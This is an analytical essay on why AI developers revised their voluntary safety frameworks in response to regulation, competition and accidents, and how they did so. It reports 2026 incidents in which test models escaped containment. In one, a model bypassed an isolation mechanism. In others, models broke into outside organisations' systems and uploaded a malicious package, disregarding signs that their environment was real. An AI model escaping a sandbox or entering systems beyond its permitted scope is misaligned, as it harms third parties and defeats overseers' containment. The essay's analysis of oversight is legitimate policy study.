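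That sequence fits the threat view, but Anthropic had been considering the change for much longer. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for it since February 2025. Trump had repealed Biden's order the month before, but Karnofsky had also just joined the company full-time to work on the policy, which explains the timing equally well.

Anthropic's first retreat also followed a political event. It published version 2.0 on 15 October 2024, sixteen days after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) shows that this version loosened both the pause commitment and the exception for reckless rivals. Anthropic had originally committed to pause scaling or delay releases if its safety procedures fell behind. In version 2.0 it said that if it couldn't implement the required safeguards immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". A narrower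 promise, to pause training until security was adequate, lasted until 2026.

Sixteen days is probably too short to write such a policy, so Anthropic likely drafted most of it while the bill was still pending, which is when the forestalling model predicts the strongest promises. The company may have waited for the veto before publishing, but there is no public evidence that it did.

### Counting the changes

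Zhu also traced 710 promises through twelve revisions by seven developers. Of the 306 existing promises that changed materially, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document or a list of recommendations. The companies also added 173 promises. These are the counts for the main revisions:

| New version | Date | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
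| Anthropic 2.0 | October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| OpenAI 2 | April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| xAI, first final version | August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| xAI, second revision | December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Anthropic 3.0 | February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Meta 2 | April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
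| xAI, third revision | June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

The proportion of weakened promises was 78% in versions published before SB 53 took effect and 72% afterwards. It would probably have changed more as the threat of regulation rose and fell if that threat were the main influence on frameworks. In three of these revisions, however, the company strengthened more promises than it weakened. xAI published one of them two days before SB 53 took effect. Meta and Google DeepMind published the other two in April 2026, probably too early to be responding to federal alarm about Mythos, which began that month. But Microsoft, Anthropic and xAI all cut more promises than they strengthened under the same state law.

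These counts give every promise the same weight, so dropping a pause commitment counts the same as reviewing a document less often. Claude models, which Anthropic makes, helped with the first round of coding, and no second person coded the texts independently. Repeated runs of the models agreed closely on whether a promise had become stronger or weaker, so the overall pattern is probably right, but differences of a few percentage points mean little.

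### Laws and frameworks copied each other

Companies' promises resemble the rules under discussion, as the threat view predicts, but often because legislators copied the companies. Anthropic published its policy five months before Wiener introduced SB 1047 and two years before Newsom signed SB 53. Williams and Freund describe the frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because the bill "would formalize practices" that the company and many of its rivals already followed.

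Some of the people behind the frameworks hoped that companies would try out practices that governments could later require. One of them was Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea in 2023. He thought the voluntary practices would be a minimum for regulation if political will turned out to be strong, and might be the best anyone could get if it was weak.

Karnofsky wanted the policies to make regulation easier to pass, not to forestall it, but a company with either aim could have written the same document. He later observed that policymakers were much more willing to require what companies already did than to require anything new. If he is right, when a company weakens its framework, the next law may be weaker too.

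The treatment of harmful manipulation shows that developers' frameworks and the EU code influenced each other. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework in 2023, before anyone had drafted the code. It dropped the category in April 2025, planning instead to address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political use of its products, and investigations of misuse (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). That week, Fortune (2025) noted that mandatory testing for disinformation had become a voluntary consideration in the European rules. The final code, published that July, made harmful manipulation one of four dangers that every signatory must assess. Google DeepMind added it to its framework two months later.

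OpenAI brought the subject back in May 2026 in a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to satisfy the "baseline legal requirements" of SB 53, the EU code and similar rules. Its threshold for severe harm is close to California's and far below the one in OpenAI's voluntary framework. In the document, OpenAI also credits METR's original proposal. METR gave the idea to companies, legislators took it from them, and it then became a legal duty for OpenAI.

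The new document covers manipulation in little detail. OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, and it calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". The company thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This suggests that a binding rule can make a company address a danger it had dropped, without making the company promise much.

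OpenAI published this framework on 28 May, a week after Trump cancelled the signing of his executive order. CIO Dive pointed out that developers still faced state and foreign rules. The framework is good evidence that companies respond to laws, but OpenAI was complying with existing rules, and the threat view is about rules that might come.

### What happened to the promises beyond the law

The forestalling model predicts that once a law has passed, companies will cut promises that go beyond its minimum. The clearest example is Microsoft, which had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, the minimum for reviews under the EU code it had signed. A review interval is a minor promise, but Microsoft said in its change log that it made the change "to align with regulatory obligations".

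Anthropic's version 3.0 partly fits this pattern. It dropped a pause commitment that SB 53 didn't require, and its largest addition was the risk report. Williams and Freund observe that these reports seem to contain broadly what developers must already send to regulators under SB 53 and the EU code. Anthropic may therefore have needed little extra work to produce them, although no law makes it publish as much as it does.

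Wu (2025) reports in *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* that in December 2025 Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Anthropic abandoned its pause commitment openly, but it did so in a voluntary policy separate from the document it uses to comply with SB 53. Six days later it also revised the risk tiers in that compliance document. Anthropic had removed the earlier versions from its website by the time Zhu looked, so outsiders couldn't check whether the tiers had become stricter or looser. SB 53 therefore didn't stop the company from changing its tiers after writing them down for regulators.

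OpenAI's record fits the prediction less well. It kept its voluntary framework after publishing the legal one, and OpenAI (2026) says the voluntary framework includes practices beyond current legal requirements. It had already weakened that framework in April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law and almost four months before the EU's duties began.

### Competition

If competition explains the changes, companies should loosen the promises that would let a rival overtake them. The frameworks' wording supports this explanation more directly than the threat explanation. The provisions on rivals that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added or widened in 2024 and 2025 depend on what other developers do, not on government action. The companies could also read one another's frameworks, so they may have copied some of the changes. Williams and Freund say many developers modelled their frameworks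 on Anthropic's.

Competition doesn't explain well why the frameworks grew. Meta added 57 promises in one revision and Anthropic added 26. But Anthropic's main additions were reports and goals, which take staff time without delaying a release, so a company facing competition can add them even while it drops a promise to stop.

The chance of regulation can also matter because of competition. As an invented example, suppose a developer would lose $200 million by keeping a safety promise alone, but only $20 million if a law made its rivals keep it too. If such a law has an even chance of passing, the developer expects to lose $110 million. If the chance falls to 10%, it expects to lose $182 million. A developer willing to pay $150 million for safety would then drop the promise, even though it never feared the law and would have welcomed it.

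Here the company made the promise for other reasons and wanted the law to restrain its rivals, but the promise still weakens when regulation becomes less likely, just as the threat view predicts. Anthropic's public arguments fit this account. It said SB 53 would stop competitors from rolling back safety commitments to gain an advantage, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement.

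A strict law would make it possible to tell these explanations apart. Companies that had feared the law would likely cut their promises back to what it requires, while companies that had worried about rivals would likely be more willing to keep burdensome promises. SB 53 is too weak for this test because it requires almost nothing that would slow a competitor down.

### Promises that began to bind

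A promise about a distant danger is easy to keep until a model comes close to posing that danger. If that explains the changes, we would expect companies to cut promises when their models approach the thresholds, whatever is happening in politics. Several cuts came at such moments. For example, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard and removed the lower threshold for automated AI research, and xAI removed thresholds that its model had exceeded.

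According to Karnofsky, Anthropic was worried about the next thresholds because its leaders thought its models might well cross them within two years. The old policy would then have required security against state-backed attackers, which he believed Anthropic couldn't achieve that quickly without something close to a pause. He described enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he didn't think the company had made unreasonable judgments.

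Companies sometimes keep a promise even after it becomes burdensome. In May 2025 Anthropic put its ASL-3 protections in place and kept developing classifiers to stop people from using its models to make weapons. Karnofsky doubted that the company would have done this as well without its policy or something very like it. The required safeguards were difficult but possible, so Anthropic may have kept its promise because the burden was acceptable.

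Capability explains the dates of these cuts better than politics does, but it also makes any effect of the threat harder to detect. More capable models alarm legislators, which raises the threat, and also bring companies closer to thresholds they would like to relax. So frameworks could weaken as the threat rose, even if the threat kept them stronger than they would otherwise have been. This may have happened in 2026, but nobody can measure it without knowing what companies would have promised under no threat.

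### The reasons companies gave

Anthropic explained version 3.0 of its policy in more detail than any other company has explained a revision. Duffy and Eadicicco report in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* that the announcement cited competition and the anti-regulatory climate in Washington. Anthropic had hoped its policy would encourage rivals to adopt similar ones and suggested that this had not worked. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors raced ahead.

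Karnofsky put more weight on flaws in the old policy, including thresholds that didn't mark a clear change in danger. Anthropic had turned on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer show that the risk was low, but nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thought a pause under such uncertainty would look like a false alarm. He also wrote that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery and had not prompted the change.

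Competition matters most in the company's own explanation. Karnofsky gives more weight to unclear thresholds and unachievable safeguards, and both treat the political climate mainly as background. This is weak evidence against a simple version of the threat view. A company that had made a promise to head off a law would be unlikely to admit it, or to say that it was withdrawing the promise because the law had failed, when blaming competition is more flattering.

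Karnofsky's description of pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments deserves more weight because it makes his employer look worse. But he had argued for the change for a year and had reason to present it as an improvement. The long preparation also supports an anonymous source's claim to Duffy and Eadicicco that the revision had nothing to do with the Pentagon dispute, although the defence secretary issued his ultimatum the same week.

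Other developers have said much less. OpenAI justified its provision on rivals by citing changes in the "frontier landscape". It said it would now track only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. It didn't mention that the threat of federal rules had fallen. Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions in version 3.0, which removed a numerical example from its threshold for AI research. Meta recorded in its change log that models at its "high" threshold had moved from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", but gave no reason. Zhu found no explanation from xAI for any of its revisions.

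Companies also disclose weakened promises less clearly than strengthened ones. Zhu found that when companies published an account of a revision, they failed to say clearly that a promise had become weaker in 70% of cases, compared with 52% for promises that had become stronger. Most of this difference comes from accounts that mention the subject of a change without saying how the promise changed. Companies didn't mention the change at all in 33% of cases for weakened promises and 30% for strengthened ones. Readers who rely on these accounts will therefore see the revisions too favourably, whether or not the companies intended this.

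### Comparing companies by exposure

The threat view also predicts that companies with more to fear from a rule will promise more. Whether a company signed the EU code is a poor measure of what it has to fear, because the AI Act binds developers whether they sign or not. The scores that Stelling and colleagues gave the frameworks in 2025 don't match the signatures either. Google signed, but Google DeepMind scored slightly below Meta, which refused to sign. In April 2026 Meta added loss of control, one of the code's four dangers, to its framework without having signed the code.

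SB 53's revenue threshold offers a better comparison in principle, because companies fall on either side of it by size and not by choice. But all five main developers are above it, so the comparison has to include less similar companies. Magic, a small American start-up, published a framework in July 2024 although its revenue was far below any threshold legislators later adopted. Stelling and colleagues gave it 8% for its plans to reduce risks, and gave 12% to Cohere, a Canadian developer with much less revenue than the large American developers. Amazon scored 23% and Microsoft 28%. The threat view predicts this pattern, but large companies can also afford more staff to write policies. xAI, which is much larger than Magic, scored only 5%, the lowest of the twelve companies scored.

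G42, the Emirati company, also fits the threat explanation poorly. It had less reason than the American developers to fear a California law, but it came third overall. That result is less reliable because SaferAI helped G42 with its framework.

None of the twelve companies with a published framework is Chinese, and no major Chinese developer has signed the EU code. Chinese developers have less to fear from California than American ones do, so their absence fits the threat explanation. But it could also be because they work under a different government, have weaker ties to the groups that developed the idea of safety frameworks, or lag some months behind the American leaders in capability.

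### Companies that wanted regulation

A company that cares a lot about safety might both promise more and support regulation. Developers that support regulation would then tend to promise more, even if the threat of laws had no effect on them. Anthropic is an example, because it published the first framework and endorsed SB 53 before the bill passed. If a company wants a rule, the prospect of that rule is hardly a threat and can't explain the company's promises.

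The objection is weaker for the other developers. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but scored almost as high as Anthropic. xAI said it supported AI safety but had the lowest score of the five. Google signed the EU code reluctantly, which suggests it was giving in to pressure more than supporting the code.

Differences in how much companies care about safety also can't easily explain why the same company changed its promises. Anthropic was presumably about as worried about catastrophe in February 2026 as it had been in 2023, and it still supported regulation, yet it dropped its most demanding commitment. Concern about safety may explain why it made that commitment before anyone else. Its decision to drop the commitment is easier to explain by stronger rivals, models approaching thresholds whose requirements it couldn't meet, and the lack of a law that would have made other developers stop too.

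## The incidents of summer 2026 and the return of the federal threat

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. By the end of September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed that models they were testing had entered real organisations' computers.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had broken into real systems. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

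Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered another company's systems, and Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had hacked an Australian government website during testing, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). Deutscher's *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed in August that the model in the Hugging Face break-in had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. OpenAI therefore couldn't blame that break-in on a simple settings mistake.

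These incidents caused no known deaths or injuries. The victims had intruders in their systems and presumably had to pay for the clean-up. For the developers, the more serious harm was that the incidents weakened their claim that they could contain a model while testing it. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-ins.

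### Was this a founding disaster?

Nobody is known to have died at Three Mile Island either, so the lack of casualties in 2026 doesn't settle the question. But the break-ins of 2026 caused much less physical damage and immediate fear than the nuclear accident, which destroyed a reactor and led tens of thousands of people to leave their homes because they feared radiation.

The incidents resemble the nuclear accident more closely in their effect on the rest of the industry. AI developers, like the utilities, could suffer for one another's accidents. Four of them also had incidents within about two months, so none could dismiss the problem as one careless rival's. OpenAI reportedly ignored warnings, which also resembles the utilities' failure to act on a known danger until after an accident.

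Jimmy Carter appointed a commission within weeks of the nuclear accident. Trump, by contrast, dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" in September 2026, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The incidents look more like a series of near misses than the catastrophe that the strong claim requires, though they do fit Barnett and King's milder version, in which a worsening problem can be enough. The size of an accident has to be judged by the harm and fear it caused, not by how the industry responded. If the self-regulation that followed an event determined whether it counted as a disaster, the strong claim would be impossible to refute.

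### What the developers changed

OpenAI acted first. Axios reported that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The pause came weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, but also after the threat of binding rules had grown. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act had been before the House since 23 July, and the European Commission had been able to fine developers since 2 August.

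The threat of federal rules rose further in September. An Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about existential risk, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. On 14 September John Thune, the Republican leader of the Senate, said of frontier models, "Guardrails there make sense to me", as Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026) report in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*. Two days later, in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) described a broader willingness among lawmakers to regulate AI development but thought regulation might take a while.

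The renewed federal threat did not produce a law that autumn. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau and colleagues. By late September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026). Developers had more reason to expect a federal law eventually, but little reason to expect one within weeks.

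OpenAI paused again on 20 September, this time stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The pause came six days after Thune's remark, but the immediate cause was a research model gaining limited internet access. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the company also halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns.

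These pauses fit poorly with both the threat view and the founding-disaster claim, which predict that companies will do less than they promise when nobody checks. The Future of Life Institute judged that by July OpenAI had weakened or voided its promise to pause, yet within weeks OpenAI paused anyway, doing more than it had clearly promised. The pauses were short, though, and OpenAI decided when to end them. Stopping training for eleven days is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended commitment to wait for adequate safeguards. By the time OpenAI paused, Anthropic had also pledged to slow down, so OpenAI had less reason to fear that its closest rival would use the time to pull ahead.

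Anthropic made its main change on 15 October, when it gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of its own employees. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company likened them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four outside organisations that study or test AI models. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), it said each would work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

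These arrangements go beyond the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined, none of which promised outside evaluators the freedom to publish. They are also the closest the industry has come to INPO's inspections. But INPO's inspectors answer to a body that all the utilities belong to, and they can compare one plant with another. An AI developer, by contrast, chooses its own assessors and negotiates what they may see.

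OpenAI described its remaining changes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds. It has introduced safety cases, and it reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release. The document came out the same month as the midterm elections, but Altman had already said on 29 September that the company needed "very confident safety cases". The idea of using safety cases therefore can't have come from the election, though the election may have affected how much OpenAI published.

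| Date | Response | Accident shortly before | Rise in the threat shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a pause of some reinforcement learning | Break-ins disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | FRONTIER Act introduced; EU enforcement begins |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gains internet access | The Senate's Republican leader supports guardrails |
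| 15 October | Anthropic gives METR staff access | September's disclosures | The Accord mentions possible laws; the industry expects Democratic gains |
| Mid-November | OpenAI announces embedded assessors | No major new disclosure | Democrats win both chambers |
| November | OpenAI describes its safety cases and release reviews | The access that led to September's pause | Democrats win both chambers |

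Every response came after a rise in the threat, as the threat view predicts. But all except the agreements with assessors also came soon after an accident, and negotiations for those agreements probably began before the election.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which had become part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

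1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and makes sure the company acts on them.

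The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The Accord created no legal requirements, regulator or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". A company that publicly claimed to follow the Accord while ignoring it might still face a suit for misleading consumers, as OpenAI now does in California over its own safety policies.

The Accord required little extra of some signatories. Deutscher points out that several of its practices were already in place. An Illinois law will also require yearly independent safety audits of frontier developers. But the Accord addresses a weakness in the safety frameworks, many of which didn't mention internal audit.

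The outside auditor is potentially the most important of the four layers, but the Accord doesn't establish a government licence for auditors or a common test of whether a company's controls are good enough. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act would require the organisations that judge the largest developers to have a government licence and to report to the government as well.

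The Accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the signatories met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. They agreed to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timeline for technical controls by 31 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The last commitment is weaker: each company "will aim to" have a board committee review its compliance by the same date, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. There is no deadline for an auditor to finish its work.

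A deadline makes a promise easier to check, because by New Year's Day anyone can ask a company who its auditor is. The task force set the dates a month after the election, which fits the threat view. But it had adopted its charter only in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), so it might have set them in December whoever had won.

### Forestalling a law or preparing one

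The first argument that the companies wanted to forestall a law is that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly proposed the Accord and then drafted it. He made the proposal at a White House state dinner for China's president on 24 September, five days before the signing, according to reports that Stan (2026) summarises in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. A company that objects to binding rules has good reason to write voluntary ones on the same subject. Zuckerberg had distanced Meta from calls for a slowdown, and in 2025 Meta had refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which normally requires outside evaluation and is backed by a law.

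Republican leaders also treated the Accord as an alternative to legislation. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, promised "steady hands" but no bill. Trump said the same day that he wouldn't support "guardrails". His AI adviser, David Sacks, said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* concludes that the US would stick to self-regulation.

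However, the text acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into laws or regulations. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". An industry that has hired auditors and agreed on minimum standards is also easier to regulate, because legislators can require what already exists and companies can't easily argue that it is impossible. Karnofsky had made the same point about safety frameworks.

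The signatories probably had different aims, and the text suited both groups. Its effect depends more on Congress than on their intentions. A Congress reluctant to act can cite the Accord as a reason to wait, while one that wants a law can use it as a first draft. If the companies signed the September text to forestall rules, they were more likely responding to a future threat than to one they faced that day, because the President who welcomed their promises openly opposed rules. They had to worry about his opponents. Three days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House.

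Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign, although both had signed the White House commitments of 2023 and the EU's code. If the aim was to forestall a law, this could be an example of the behavior in Dawson and Segerson's model, where a company leaves that effort to others and still benefits if it works. Alternatively, the two companies' lawyers may have wanted more than five days to read the text.

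### The midterm elections

On 3 November Democrats won control of the House and the Senate. Franzen (2026) reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that the party took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans. The vote changed no rules, since the new majorities begin in January 2027, but it did change what developers could expect.

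Representative Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's lead Democratic sponsor, argued in the Transformer essay *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) that voters had asked for AI rules. She cited exit polls in which voters called AI and data centres a major factor in their choice for Congress. She also cited more than 40 local measures on data centres in ten states, where voters chose limits in all but one case. She has an obvious interest in this reading. People who vote against a data centre may be worried about electricity bills or noise, and may have no opinion on whether a model could help make a weapon. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, observes that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign, though the result could still lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

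Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to be stricter than the version she and Obernolte introduced in July, whose requirements she now calls "table stakes". The new version would give independent evaluators embedded access to the largest developers. It would also make companies report near misses as well as critical safety incidents, a requirement that would probably cover break-ins like those of the summer. The government could order specific corrections, or pause a model, when a developer fails to reduce catastrophic risk adequately. The July bill allowed a suspension only for an imminent catastrophic risk.

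Anthropic and OpenAI had let embedded evaluators in before Trahan announced this revision. As with safety frameworks, a legislator was proposing to require what leading companies had begun to do. Her bill would therefore be easier for those two developers to comply with than for any competitor without embedded evaluators.

Senator Maria Cantwell had also published a framework for frontier AI before the election. Londoño (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law would help only if it preempted state laws. An outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, followed on 19 November.

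The President is the main obstacle to all of them. Londoño (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a new law has to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, or 67 votes in the Senate if everyone is present. If Democrats lost no seats of their own, they will have about 54 votes and would need about 13 Republicans. Thune's support for guardrails suggests that some Republicans might vote for a bill, but voting to override their own party's president is much harder.

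The President's veto limits how much the election changes the threat of a federal law. Suppose, with invented figures, that the old Congress had a 10% chance of passing a safety bill and Trump had a 50% chance of signing it. The chance of a law was then 5%. If the new Congress has a 60% chance of passing a bill, but a Democratic bill has only a 20% chance of becoming law once passed, the chance of a law is 12%. Congress is then six times as likely to pass a bill, but the chance of a law has only a little more than doubled. Democrats could raise that 20% by writing a milder bill, which would also burden developers less. Wiener made the same trade in California when he followed SB 1047 with SB 53. Londoño sees the veto as an opportunity for this kind of compromise.

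Democrats have other ways to put pressure on developers. They can hold investigations, block the President's nominees, and attach AI rules to a spending bill that he would be reluctant to veto, just as Republicans tried to attach preemption to the defence bill. Their victory also makes Congress less likely to preempt state laws without putting much in their place. The expected cost of the state laws therefore rose on election night for any company that had hoped for such preemption, even if Congress never passes anything. Several states were planning to go further. According to Trahan, California will soon certify independent evaluators, and New York's governor wants to build on the RAISE Act.

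### Share prices and lawsuits

Technology shares fell by $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote, Smith reports. The fall is a poor measure of the threat to frontier developers, although investors' expectations of regulation are otherwise hard to observe.

The fall is a poor measure of the threat of binding rules on frontier developers. It was largest among the "Magnificent Seven", a group of technology giants that includes Apple, which isn't a leading frontier developer, and excludes OpenAI and Anthropic. It also reflected everything investors feared from a Democratic Congress. For example, limits on data centres would directly reduce sales of Nvidia's chips, while a duty to publish a safety framework would not. Taxes and competition policy could matter more to Alphabet or Meta than any safety rule.

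The fines are also too small to explain the fall. The largest civil penalty in the July version of the FRONTIER Act was $10 million a day. A company fined that amount every day for a year would owe $3.65 billion, about 0.15% of the value lost. An order to withdraw a model could cost far more, but such orders could explain much of the fall only if investors thought them likely. Finally, share prices respond to surprises, so if investors had already expected a Democratic victory, prices would have moved little on the day, even though the threat was just as high.

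Lawsuits posed a threat that did not depend on Congress. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Lau and colleagues note that Florida had already asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

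A halt would impose extreme costs on these companies, greater than those of any bill before Congress, but a court is unlikely to order one under a general consumer law. The expected cost is therefore hard to estimate. Meanwhile, the nonprofits' suit may discourage companies from disclosing risks. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu. If plaintiffs can use such statements against a company, its lawyers have a reason to remove them, just as SB 53 gives lawyers a reason to remove ambitious promises.

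### Why accident and threat are hard to separate here

Until July 2026, an observer could look for moments when the threat of binding rules changed and nothing else did. The best example was Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, because any later change in the safety frameworks was at least not a response to an accident.

From late July until the election, timing can't show whether developers acted because of the threat of binding rules or because of the accidents. OpenAI's pause in August followed the FRONTIER Act and the start of European enforcement, but it also followed the Hugging Face break-in, so its date fits both explanations. The same is true of the September pause and of Anthropic's agreement with METR.

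The accidents also raised the threat of binding rules. One sponsor of the FRONTIER Act justified it by citing an AI system's escape from a test, and even the voluntary Accord has a clause about models that hack into other systems. So even if a company acted only because it feared a law, the accidents would still have contributed indirectly. Showing that the threat alone was enough would require knowing what companies would have done if Congress had become equally active without any break-ins.

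Alarm about the technology rose at the same time. Amodei's essay and the resignation at Anthropic came from people who were worried about it, and both influenced legislators and engineers. Investors were another source of pressure. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Altman said OpenAI would delay its own sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", Basu reports. A company about to sell shares might let in outside evaluators to reassure buyers, whatever it expected from Congress.

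The content of the responses helps somewhat in separating the effect of the accidents from that of the threat of binding rules. OpenAI cut its training systems off from the internet to repair the fault that had let a model out, and it would have had reason to do so under any government. Outside auditors and board committees are closer to what the bills called for than to a repair. The accidents therefore plausibly explain most of the new containment measures, and the threat explains more of the new oversight. But a company that has just found its own tests to be unsafe also has a practical reason to want outsiders to look at them.

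Comparing companies is of limited help in separating the effect of an accident from the effect of a threat of government action. Meta also had an incident and faced the same Congress as OpenAI, but its chief executive rejected calls for a slowdown, while OpenAI stopped training. This suggests that neither an accident nor a threat determines a company's response by itself. But OpenAI had the more notorious accident and also faced the greater threat, because California's attorney general was investigating it.

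The election is the one large change in the threat that didn't coincide with a new accident, and OpenAI's embedded assessors and the Accord's deadlines both came after it. But it is a weaker test of the threat's effect than January 2025, because the industry had expected the result since at least early October, and agreements with four outside organisations are hard to negotiate in two weeks. If Trahan is right that AI influenced how people voted, the summer's break-ins may also have helped elect the Congress that now poses the threat.
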